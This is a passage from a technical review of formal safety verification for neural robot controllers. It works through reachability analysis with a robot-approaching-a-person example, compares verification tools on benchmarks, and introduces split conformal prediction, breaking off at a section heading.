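# Formal safety verification of learned robot controllers with reachability analysis and conformal prediction

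## What it means to guarantee that a learned robot is safe

A learned controller, or policy, is a function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. It is usually a neural network, and its behavior comes from training instead of rules an engineer wrote. Formal safety verification establishes, with a proof or with a stated probability, that a robot under such a controller stays out of states in which it could injure someone or damage something. Two families of methods address this problem. Reachability analysis bounds every state the robot could enter, and conformal prediction derives a probability bound from a finite set of trial runs.

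Factory robots mostly avoided the safety problem because, as Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, conventional robots worked in closed spaces that kept people out, where pressing an emergency stop could end an incident. Robots driven by large pretrained networks are heading for homes, restaurants and nursing care, where contact with people is part of the job. Their controllers are also harder to check. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that nobody can tell how a neural policy will behave from its weights, that its performance can drop outside the training conditions, and that small deliberate changes to its input can disrupt its output.

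### The closed loop

A controller's action moves the robot, and the movement changes what the controller receives next. Engineers call this a closed loop and often write it in discrete time steps:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k)

- x_k is the state at step k: a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and headings, that describes the robot and whatever matters around it.
- π is the policy, and π(x_k) is the action it produces in that state, often written u_k.
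- w_k is the disturbance: wheel slip, wind, a person's movement. The analyst gives it a bounded range and lets it take any value in that range.
- f stands for the dynamics, meaning the physics and all the machinery between a command and the resulting motion.

Because w_k can take many values, each state has a set of possible successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines its systems this way, with a network as π and a bounded set of perturbations.

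Safety is a property of the whole control loop, so checking the network alone cannot establish it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking a trained network against a specification from checking a control system that contains a network, where the specification concerns the states of the machine. Checking the network alone can establish that a policy never commands more than 1 metre per second, but the robot's position after fifty such commands also depends on the dynamics f and the disturbance w.

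The boundary between π and f is partly a choice. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) sent a learned policy's commands to a robot arm through a conventional controller that kept the tool moving slower than 0.43 metres per second and at least a centimetre above the table. In the model, such a limiter is part of f, and a proof may rely on it.

The formula also assumes that the policy receives the state itself. A camera-driven policy receives an image, so the loop contains π(h(x_k)), where h maps the scene to pixels, and nobody can write h down exactly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an emergency-braking benchmark that avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a generative network. The network turns the distance to an obstacle and four bounded random numbers into the controller's visual input. A proof about this loop covers the substitute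 camera but doesn't establish how well the result carries over to a real one.

### A robot approaching a person

A small example makes the symbols concrete. A mobile robot drives towards a person, and the state is the gap d between them in metres. Each step lasts a tenth of a second:

d_{k+1} = d_k − 0.1u_k + w_k, with |w_k| ≤ 0.02

Here u_k is the robot's speed towards the person in metres per second. The learned policy is u = 0.5(d − 1), clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The robot drives forward when the gap d exceeds 1 metre, stops at exactly 1 metre and backs away when the person is closer. Two ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, can compute this function exactly, so it can stand in for a very small neural network. The robot starts with d between 2.0 and 2.4 metres, and it is safe if d ≥ 0.5 metres at every step.

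The bound on w_k, two centimetres per step, allows for some wheel slip and for a person who sways or shuffles. It does not cover a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, who gets 14 centimetres closer in a single step. Anything proved about this loop holds only while the disturbance stays within the two-centimetre bound.

### From fifty neurons to billions of parameters

Research on closed-loop proofs has mostly used small neural controllers, which receive a short list of numbers and return one or a few commands. The benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a recurring competition for verification tools, show roughly how small these controllers are. The 2025 set, which Akinwande and colleagues used in *Closing the Loop*, covers nine systems, including a cruise control, a pendulum and a quadrotor. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, and their controllers have 50 to 512 hidden neurons.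 The largest controller, which docks a spacecraft, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and roughly 68,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A diffusion policy samples its actions from a learned distribution. It starts from random noise in the shape of an action sequence and cleans it up over several rounds. In the notation of Chi and colleagues, lightly adapted, one round is

A^{j−1} = α(A^j − γε(O, A^j, j) + z)

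where A^j is the noisy action sequence with j rounds to go, O is what the robot observes, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, z is a little fresh noise, and α and γ set the size of the correction. Flow matching is a close relative in which the network learns a velocity that carries the noise to an action. The denoising networks of Chi and colleagues have 9 to 264 million parameters, and the image-processing part adds up to 45 million. Sampling has a purpose: when a robot can push a block round its left or its right side, the policy can represent both options and commit to one of them. The price for the analyst is that π(x_k) no longer has a single value, so the random draw has to enter the model as a further disturbance. These policies also plan ahead. In the real block-pushing task the policy predicted 16 actions and executed 6 at ten per second, so for 0.6 seconds no new image could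 change its plan.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is even larger. Its developers take a network pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters and that a newer group has fewer than one billion. Many VLAs produce their actions by diffusion or flow matching, so they are also generative policies. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached an action module to a backbone of 552 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest robot policy in Kadam and Parsa's survey, and still obtained a batch of actions in a median of 216 milliseconds. Even a VLA with 3 billion parameters has more than 40,000 times as many as the spacecraft controller.

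### Safety, stability and task success

People use "safe" for several properties that a robot can have or lack independently of one another.

The simplest specification requires the robot to stay in a safe set S, which is the set of states the designer allows. The state x_k must lie in S at every step k up to some horizon, for every permitted initial state and every permitted disturbance. In the example, S is the set of gaps of at least half a metre. A robot that does nothing often meets this requirement, so many specifications also require the robot to reach a goal.

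A reach-avoid property requires a robot to reach a goal while staying safe. In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues require every trajectory to enter the goal set at some step and to avoid the unsafe set at every step within the horizon. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) gives a probabilistic version. It defines the set of starting states from which, with probability greater than a threshold p, the system reaches its target within a fixed time and before entering the unsafe region. Under this definition, a run succeeds once it reaches the target, even if the robot enters the unsafe region afterwards, which matters when the robot is near people.

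Stability concerns where the motion settles. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches its target. Manganaris and colleagues contrast it with a barrier function, which shows that a system starting on the safe side of a boundary never crosses it. A stable robot can still be unsafe, for example if it lunges to 0.3 metres from a person before settling at 1 metre. A robot that circles the person forever at 3 metres is safe, even though it never settles.

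Research on learning from demonstrations has mostly measured task success. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) adds that the field has no universal definition of safety. It argues that when nobody can guarantee safety, a robot should often decline to run its policy and accept the poor score. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) treats success and safety as separate events and aims for a high probability that both occur in the same run.

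A high success rate is poor evidence that a policy is safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applied explicit safety limits to 24 VLA policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, and found that ranking the policies by success gives a different order from ranking them by safety. On LIBERO, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on average, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one limit. These figures count broken limits, not injuries, and a contact of 201 newtons against a ceiling of 200 counts the same as one of 500. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore also grades how severe each violation is.

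A safety guarantee is only as good as the definition of the safe set. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts dangerous instructions, misunderstood goals and skipped preconditions among the safety failures of robots that handle objects. A safe set defined only by distance from obstacles can miss such failures, since a robot could stay clear of every obstacle and still pour the wrong liquid into a glass.

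### Three strengths of evidence

Kim and colleagues classify safety claims as formal, statistical or empirical. These types differ in what could still go wrong even if the claim is true.

A worst-case proof shows that a model of the robot stays safe from every starting state in a given set and under every sequence of disturbances within a given range. Its weakness is that the model may differ from the real robot. In *Closing the Loop*, for instance, Akinwande and colleagues followed the benchmark organisers' guidance and replaced continuous motion with a step-by-step approximation, so their proofs apply only to the approximated states at those steps. Failure to find a proof is also weak evidence that the robot is unsafe. The tools compute sets of reachable states that are larger than the true ones, and when such a set overlaps the unsafe region, the result is "inconclusive" because the true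 set may not overlap it.

A probability bound from samples allows failures but limits how often they happen. It has the form P(x_k stays in S up to the horizon) ≥ 1 − ε and can be computed from the runs without a formula for f. For example, if 300 runs are drawn independently from the conditions of use and all stay in S, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This bound applies to new runs only if they resemble the sampled ones. It is also an average over those runs, so a robot with a 1% failure rate could fail every time in a situation that makes up one run in a hundred.

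Testing shows only what happened in the runs that somebody chose to carry out. Industry relies on it widely because it works for systems of any size, but, as Akinwande and colleagues write in the FABRIC paper, it cannot provide formal guarantees. Tests can reveal failures, but they cannot prove that a system is safe in cases nobody tested. If the engineers had picked the rooms and the lighting themselves, the 300 safe runs above would show only that the robot was safe in those runs. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, presents methods that avoided collisions in randomised simulations and on a delivery robot running all the software on board. It states that a verification step is still missing between this evidence and a formal closed-loop certificate.

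The three cannot be simply ranked. A proof is the strongest evidence for the claim it establishes, but that claim may cover only four state variables and a disturbance of two centimetres. A thousand well-sampled runs in kitchens may be more useful to someone deciding whether to let a robot into one. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about layers of a system, noting that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact when the arm carries it out.

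### Verification and certification

Verification establishes by computation that a property holds for a given model and policy, and anyone with the same files can repeat the computation. Certification is a decision by an authority or independent assessor that a particular product meets the requirements of the relevant laws or standards, based on evidence about the product and its intended use.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a mathematical guarantee with official approval. Control engineers call Lyapunov and barrier functions "certificates", and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses "certified" for controllers with formal guarantees on their closed-loop behaviour. This kind of certification involves no authority, so a certified controller may not be approved for use anywhere. An assessor can also approve a machine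 whose network nobody has verified, if other parts of the machine keep people safe.

The assessor also has to judge matters that the proof takes as given. For the robot approaching a person, a computation can determine whether the gap stays above half a metre when the disturbance is at most two centimetres per step. The assessor must decide whether two centimetres is reasonable for a hospital corridor, whether the sensor measures d correctly in poor light, and whether half a metre is enough.

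## Computing every state a neural controller can reach

Forward reachability analysis takes all the states a robot might start in and computes, for each later time step, a set that contains every state the robot could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the modelled robot is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. Computing with sets lets the analysis cover infinitely many runs at once, unlike a simulation, which follows one run at a time.

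### From one set to the next

Let X_0 be the set of starting states and W the range of the disturbance. The exact reachable sets follow from the loop equation:

R_0 = X_0, and R_{k+1} = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_k, w in W }

With nonlinear dynamics and a neural controller, computing these sets exactly is generally intractable, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that provably contains R_k. It usually also contains some states that the robot can never reach. One round of the computation has three parts:

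1. Take the current set, which is X_0 at first, and compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output over the whole of it.
2. Send the current set, the bounds on the action and the full disturbance range through the dynamics, and enclose the result in a new set.
3. Check that the new set lies inside the safe set, then repeat the round with the new set as the current one.

Each set contains every state reachable in one step from the previous set, so the guarantee carries over from step to step. A real robot also moves between commands, and tools for continuous motion cover that interval with a chain of sets called flowpipes. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes them in detail.

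If the over-approximation stays inside the safe set, the robot is safe in the model. If part of it lies outside, the result is "unknown", so many tools also search for real violations. CORA, a long-established reachability tool, first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. Analysts can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting states that lead to them.

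### Two verdicts on one safe controller

The robot approaching a person shows how much the result depends on the bounding method. The gap d follows d_{k+1} = d_k − 0.1u_k + w_k with |w_k| ≤ 0.02, and the policy is u = 0.5(d − 1). The robot starts between 2.0 and 2.4 metres away and must never come closer than 0.5 metres. The limits on u have no effect at gaps below 3 metres, so they can be ignored here.

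The simplest method bounds the network's output first and then the dynamics. For gaps from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, the speed u lies between 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second. The lower bound on the next gap combines the smallest gap, the highest speed and the worst disturbance: 2.0 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 1.91 metres. The upper bound is 2.4 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 2.37 metres. Both bounds are valid, but they pair gaps and speeds that cannot occur together, because the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 2.0 metres and reaches 0.7 only when the gap is 2.4 metres.

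In general, this method turns an interval from l to h into

l' = l − 0.05(h − 1) − 0.02

h' = h − 0.05(l − 1) + 0.02

Each step multiplies the width h − l by 1.05 and adds 0.04. The midpoint moves towards 1 metre, as it should, but the interval widens by more at each step. At step 18 the lower end falls to 0.43 metres and the proof fails.

The alternative is to insert the policy into the dynamics before bounding anything:

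d_{k+1} = d_k − 0.05(d_k − 1) + w_k = 0.95d_k + 0.05 + w_k

Now l' = 0.95l + 0.03 and h' = 0.95h + 0.07. Each step multiplies the width by 0.95 and adds 0.04, so the width levels off at 0.8 metres. The lower end falls from 2.0 towards 0.6 metres and never goes below it.

| Step | d and u treated as independent (m) | Dependence kept (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 to 2.40 | 2.00 to 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.91 to 2.37 | 1.93 to 2.35 |
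| 5 | 1.56 to 2.29 | 1.68 to 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.14 to 2.30 | 1.44 to 2.00 |
| 17 | 0.53 to 2.48 | 1.19 to 1.82 |
| 18 | 0.43 to 2.52 | 1.16 to 1.80 |

Both columns use the same robot, network and disturbance. The controller is safe, and the cruder method gives "unknown" at step 18 only because it includes the impossible combinations.

The better bounds also prove that if the gap is between 0.6 and 2.4 metres, the next gap is too, so the gap stays in that range forever. Control engineers call such a range an invariant set. Most neural controllers have no known invariant set, and their proofs hold only up to a fixed time horizon, often a few seconds.

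### Intervals, lines and polynomials

For a larger network, the analyst cannot simplify the loop by hand as above, and needs an algorithm that bounds the network's actions while preserving as much of their dependence on the input as possible.

Interval bound propagation does not preserve how the action depends on the state. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer, and returns a range for the action. This is very fast, but it gives the results in the left-hand column of the table. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) object, as the example does, that a controller would not apply both of its extreme actions in every state.

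Their method uses affine bounds, which they compute with an algorithm called CROWN. It returns two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers:

A_L x + b_L ≤ π(x) ≤ A_U x + b_U for every x in the current set

Once these functions are substituted into the dynamics, the state x appears in both terms and partly cancels, as d did. If the dynamics are linear, finding the extreme next states then requires solving only linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers solve quickly.

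The two lines come from the individual neurons. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a and b. If this range is entirely positive or entirely negative, a straight line describes the ReLU exactly. If the range includes zero, the ReLU is "unstable" and its graph bends at zero. CROWN then encloses the graph between two lines, the upper of which is b(z − a)/(b − a). For inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, this upper line equals 0.25 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Such errors pass through the later layers and add up.

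The robot's policy has two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(0.5(d − 1) + 1) − ReLU(0.5(d − 1) − 1) − 1

At every gap in the table, one of them is on and the other is off, so neither is unstable. The upper and lower lines therefore coincide, and CROWN gives the right-hand column exactly. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) points out that interval bounds are the special case of CROWN in which every line is flat, and that a smaller input set makes the lines fit more tightly.

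A Taylor model replaces the lines with a polynomial p and an interval I that covers the remaining error, so that π(x) always lies in p(x) + I. For example, Wang and colleagues enclose the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for inputs near zero by

0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with an error between −0.00008 and 0.00019

Their tool, POLAR-Express, passes such models through the network layer by layer and then through the dynamics. The result describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, which preserves the dependence between them over many steps. POLAR-Express compares candidate polynomials for a neuron after combining them with the preceding layer, because the most accurate polynomial for the neuron alone can produce a larger total error. In one of their examples, the total error was about ±0.047 with the more accurate polynomial and ±0.025 with a less accurate one.

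In systems with two or more state variables, the wrapping effect also loosens the bounds. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, the sides of the box are 1.41 times as long as the square's. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long as the square's. Manganaris and colleagues say this effect is why errors compound so quickly when a tool simply alternates between bounding the network and bounding the dynamics. POLAR-Express reduces the effect within the network by keeping the sequence of linear maps as a formula and computing a box only at the end.

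### Splitting the set and bounding several steps at once

An analyst can also get tighter bounds by dividing the starting set into small pieces and analyzing each one. Everett and colleagues compared their linear programs with an earlier method based on semidefinite programs, which give tighter bounds but are slower to solve. When they used some of the time saved to split the starting set, they reduced the slack in the bounds tenfold in half the computing time.

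In the example of the robot and the person, splitting the starting set helps little. With two halves, the crude method fails at step 20 instead of step 18. Even with infinitely many pieces, it fails at step 23, because the disturbance widens every piece again. Splitting the current set again at every step works. If no piece is wider than 10 centimetres, the lower end stays above 0.5 metres, and the analysis never needs more than ten pieces.

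Analyzing ten pieces takes little computation in one dimension. For a drone with 12 state variables, cutting every variable's range in half produces 4,096 pieces, and cutting each into ten produces a trillion. Tools therefore have to choose which variables to cut.

Bounding several steps at once removes slack in a different way. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish concrete analysis, which computes a new set after every step, from symbolic analysis, which treats many steps as one function of the starting state. In the example that function is

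d_k = 1 + 0.95^k(d_0 − 1) + w_{k−1} + 0.95w_{k−2} + … + 0.95^{k−1}w_0

The disturbance terms add up to at most 0.02/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4 metres, which again gives the limit of 0.6. With several state variables, symbolic analysis also avoids much of the wrapping effect, because it doesn't use intermediate boxes. However, the problem to solve is larger, since a ten-step analysis has to contain ten copies of the network. Akinwande and colleagues encode the network and enclosures of the dynamics as mixed-integer linear programs, in which each unstable ReLU typically adds a yes-or-no variable.

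### How large a system the tools can handle

Wang and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, even those that move in discrete steps. This means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it ever reaches a given state. Over-approximation avoids this limit by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

Bounding the network is hard even without the dynamics. Network verification is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the complexity of its exact sets grows with the total number of unstable ReLUs, which depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

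*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of current tools. It tests four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. The networks had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows how long three of the tools took to produce a proof. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, so its times are not directly comparable.

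| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

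The quadrotor must climb to a set height and stay there within a five-second run, starting from anywhere within 0.4 metres of the origin in each direction. The CROWN-Reach proof required splitting this starting range into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach produced a proof only after its developers made the range a hundred times narrower in every direction.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and simple dynamics, but it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target and is nonlinear in the position and velocity variables. The simulated runs look stable, but the set computed by CORA grows explosively. Wang and colleagues proved a smaller version of this task in about 45 seconds, with a quarter as many neurons per layer and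 starting positions from a square 2 metres wide instead of 36.

Training also affects how long a proof takes. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states. With CORA, the proof took 2.3 seconds for the robust controller and 412 seconds for the ordinary one. A team that wants a proof can therefore gain more from changing the training than from using a faster verifier.

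Frequent commands make proofs harder. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart by issuing a command every 0.02 seconds, and the specification covers 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after its developers had reduced each starting range to 40% of its length. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a higher control frequency normally improves control, but each additional step adds approximation error, which shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe.

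The tools have become faster since 2023, when POLAR-Express needed 529 seconds with 12 threads on a similar 12-state quadrotor, and none of the six tools that Wang and colleagues compared it with produced a valid proof. Recent progress on the competition benchmarks has been mostly in speed. The verdicts were essentially the same in 2026 as in 2025, but JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

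Larger systems appear outside the competition. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables over 100 steps, or two seconds. Its computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as a set built from 100,000 sampled runs. The sampled set is smaller than the true one, so the actual overestimate is probably lower. The same method handled an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. These results suggest that a few dozen state variables are feasible when the starting set is small and the system has a favourable structure. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) still describes scaling to many dimensions and long horizons as limited. Vision-language-action models are far larger than any network in these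 tests, so researchers who want proofs for robots that use them verify a small controller around the model instead.

### Putting a camera in the loop

Some proofs replace a camera with a generative network that takes the state and random numbers as input. A reachability analysis has to allow every value of those numbers at every step, so the resulting set of images is far larger than the set the camera would produce.

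In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random numbers by using a deterministic world model, a network that turns the physical state into a single greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. Most of the image is irrelevant to the controller, so training gives more weight to the pixels that influence the controller's action. To find these pixels, Geng and colleagues cover small patches of each real image and measure how much the action changes. They also penalise the world model whenever the controller acts differently on the generated image and the real one. The world model and the controller together form one network from state to action, to which the usual bounding methods apply.

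The tests used a braking car in the CARLA driving simulator and three standard control tasks, over 20 steps each. The controllers were small, with about 37,000 parameters. For each set of starting states, the analysis gives an interval for the safety margin, which is positive when the run meets the specification. These intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generative network that takes random numbers as input. The largest gain was on cart-pole, where the width fell from 0.963 to 0.014.

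Tighter bounds take much longer to compute when images are involved. For the braking car, interval bounds took 0.13 seconds per starting box and left the margin uncertain by 1.96 metres. A fast variant of CROWN reduced that uncertainty to 0.62 metres but took 1.85 seconds, and full CROWN reduced it to 0.23 metres but took 98 seconds. Geng and colleagues attributed 67–78% of the excess width, on average, to the image and the controller, and the rest to the dynamics.

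They then tried to prove every state in the starting set safe or unsafe within a fixed computing time. Their method splits a piece of the set along the variable that most changes the controller's actions. After 800 seconds, 8% of the cart-pole starting set remained undecided, compared with 22% when they halved every variable. For the braking car, 56% remained undecided. The decided part includes states from which the car provably violates the specification, so less than half of the set was proved safe.

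All these results are for the loop with the substitute camera. Geng and colleagues measured how far it departs from the loop with the original images. The runs differed by less than 1% of the state range on the three control tasks and by 4.45% on the braking car. These figures are averages over test runs, not guaranteed limits. The scenes were also simple, and Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. An earlier proof for a taxiing aircraft, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues extended, relied on even greater simplification, with colour images of 200 by 360 pixels shrunk to greyscale images of 8 by 16.

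### Where the model and the world differ

A reachability proof applies to the equations that the analyst wrote down, and the single-pendulum benchmark shows how much the result can depend on them. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds brings the pendulum into its target range in time. In immrax, where the command changes continuously, a run from one corner of the starting set misses the deadline. Both results are correct for their own model, even though the network and the pendulum are identical. Other benchmarks are further from real machines. The competition's airplane, for example, has a mass of 1, gravity of 1 and equal moments of inertia about all three axes.

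In the example of the robot and the person, an error in the model can invalidate the proof. If the disturbance can reach w metres per step, the guaranteed minimum gap is 1 − 20w metres. This is 0.6 metres for a disturbance of 2 centimetres and exactly 0.5 for 2.5 centimetres, so the proof holds only if additional wheel slip is at most half a centimetre per step. A person who walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, from 2 metres away, is inside the half-metre limit after one second.

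Sensing errors reduce the margin in a similar way. The method of Everett and colleagues can account for bounded measurement noise in the proof. If the robot misjudges the gap by up to e metres, its guaranteed minimum becomes 0.6 − e metres, so an error of 10 centimetres removes the whole margin. No such bound covers a sensor that fails to detect the person at all.

Proofs usually treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the robot's processor rounds every result. Suppose the deployed controller rounds its speed to the nearest hundredth of a metre per second. Rounding can then change the gap by up to an extra half a millimetre per step. The analyst can add this to the disturbance, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.59 metres. Otherwise, the proof applies to a slightly different controller from the one deployed. The verification software can also contain errors. Wang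 and colleagues found that the sets CORA computed for their quadrotor in 2023 did not contain all the simulated runs, as a correct over-approximation must.

Some hazards do not appear in the specification. The example's policy backs the robot away whenever the person is closer than 1 metre. The model does not include a second person standing behind the robot, so the proof would remain valid even if the robot reversed into that person.

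Critics of proof-based safety generalise from such cases. They argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for kitchens, hospital corridors or human behaviour. Even with such rules, they say, nobody could fully measure the starting conditions or confirm that the physical robot matches the one in the proof in every detail. They therefore regard a formal guarantee about a robot among people as an estimate, because the model it relies on is an estimate.

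Defenders reply that a proof can use an inexact model if its disturbance range is wide enough to contain the system's real behavior. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues apply this idea on a small scale by replacing a complicated vision-based controller with simple linear models and adding enough uncertainty to each one to cover the difference. An engineer can treat friction, wheel slip or a changing payload in the same way.

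The robot can also check the assumption while it is running. After each step it can calculate the disturbance that has just occurred:

w_k = d_{k+1} − d_k + 0.1u_k

If the result exceeds 2 centimetres, the proof no longer applies and the robot should switch to a fallback. With the person walking towards the robot, this check would trigger the fallback after a tenth of a second, when the gap is still 1.81 metres. The fallback needs its own safety argument, because the person could still walk into a stopped robot.

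The reply is convincing for quantities that engineers can measure and bound, such as wheel slip, but much weaker for people. A disturbance range that covers someone walking would have to allow 14 centimetres per step, and the example's controller is unsafe over that range, so no tool could prove it safe. The designer would need a more cautious controller or a rule that keeps walking people away from the robot. Neither bounds nor runtime checks help with a hazard that nobody thought to include, such as the second person behind the robot.

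Engineers usually estimate the disturbance range from a finite number of measured runs, so larger errors than those measured may occur. Geng and colleagues face the same problem with their substitute camera, and they propose a statistical bound on its deviation from the real camera as future work.

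## Conformal prediction: from trial runs to a probability bound

For the robot approaching a person, engineers could use conformal prediction to replace the assumed disturbance limit of two centimetres. They would record the largest disturbance in each of 99 runs and compute a limit that disturbances in the next run would stay within, with a chosen probability.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. The original form retrains the model for every candidate outcome. Engineers mostly use split conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that trains the model once and keeps separate runs for calibration.

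### The threshold and the ranking argument

Suppose a neural network forecasts where a person will be one second from now. Split conformal prediction then works as follows:

1. Train the network on one set of runs and make no further changes to it.
2. Choose a score that is larger when a run agrees less with the forecast. Here it is the distance in metres between the forecast position and the actual one.
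3. Compute the score for n further runs, the calibration set.
4. Choose a failure probability α, sort the n scores and take the m-th smallest as the threshold q, where m = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.

The score of a new run then satisfies

P(S_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the person will be inside a circle of radius q around the forecast position with probability at least 1 − α, and a planner can keep the robot out of that circle. The choice of score depends on the purpose. Failure alarms for generative policies, for instance, often score how unusual the robot's situation looks.

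The proof uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the new score is sorted together with the n calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the list. *Robust Validation* (2020) states that the new score's rank is uniform on 1 to n+1, with ties broken at random. The new score is therefore among the m smallest with probability m/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because m is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.

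The threshold q is the m-th smallest of the n calibration scores alone, but leaving out the new score doesn't affect the result. If the new score is among the m smallest of all n+1 scores, at most m − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed q. Otherwise, at least m calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds q.

When ties are impossible, the probability is exactly m/(n+1), which is above the target by at most 1/(n+1). This does not limit the size of the circle. With a poor forecaster, the probability still reaches 95%, but the circle may fill the corridor.

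In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked the bound on a simulated robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. They repeated the procedure 500 times with the probability bound set at 95%. The new sensor error stayed below the threshold in 96.3% of the repetitions with 100 calibration samples and in 95.7% with 1,000.

The argument needs the n+1 runs to be exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines runs as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable, but dependent runs can be too. Suppose a team picks one robot at random from a fleet and uses it for all the runs, including the new one. The runs are dependent because they share that robot's worn wheels, but reordering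 them does not change their joint distribution. If the new run uses a different robot, the guarantee no longer applies.

If the runs are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same fixed function scores each run. A team can lose this property by accident if, in an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, it trains two predictors and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The calibration runs have then influenced the choice of predictor but the new run has not, so the guarantee no longer holds.

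### How many runs a probability requires

With 99 calibration runs, n + 1 is 100 and the ranks are easy to read off:

- For α = 0.05, m = 95, and the threshold is the 95th smallest score.
- For α = 0.01, m = 99, and the threshold is the largest score.
- For α = 0.005, m is 99.5 rounded up to 100. There is no 100th calibration score, so the threshold is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

Any α below 0.01 gives the same result as 0.005. In general, a finite threshold requires m ≤ n, which means (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Multiplying out gives α(n+1) ≥ 1, or

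n ≥ 1/α − 1

Bounding the failure probability at one in a thousand therefore takes at least 999 runs, and bounding it at one in a million takes at least 999,999. The hourly failure targets in machine safety standards are thus hard to meet with trial runs alone. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold is always the largest score, so one unusual run can make it too large to be useful.

### Covering a whole run

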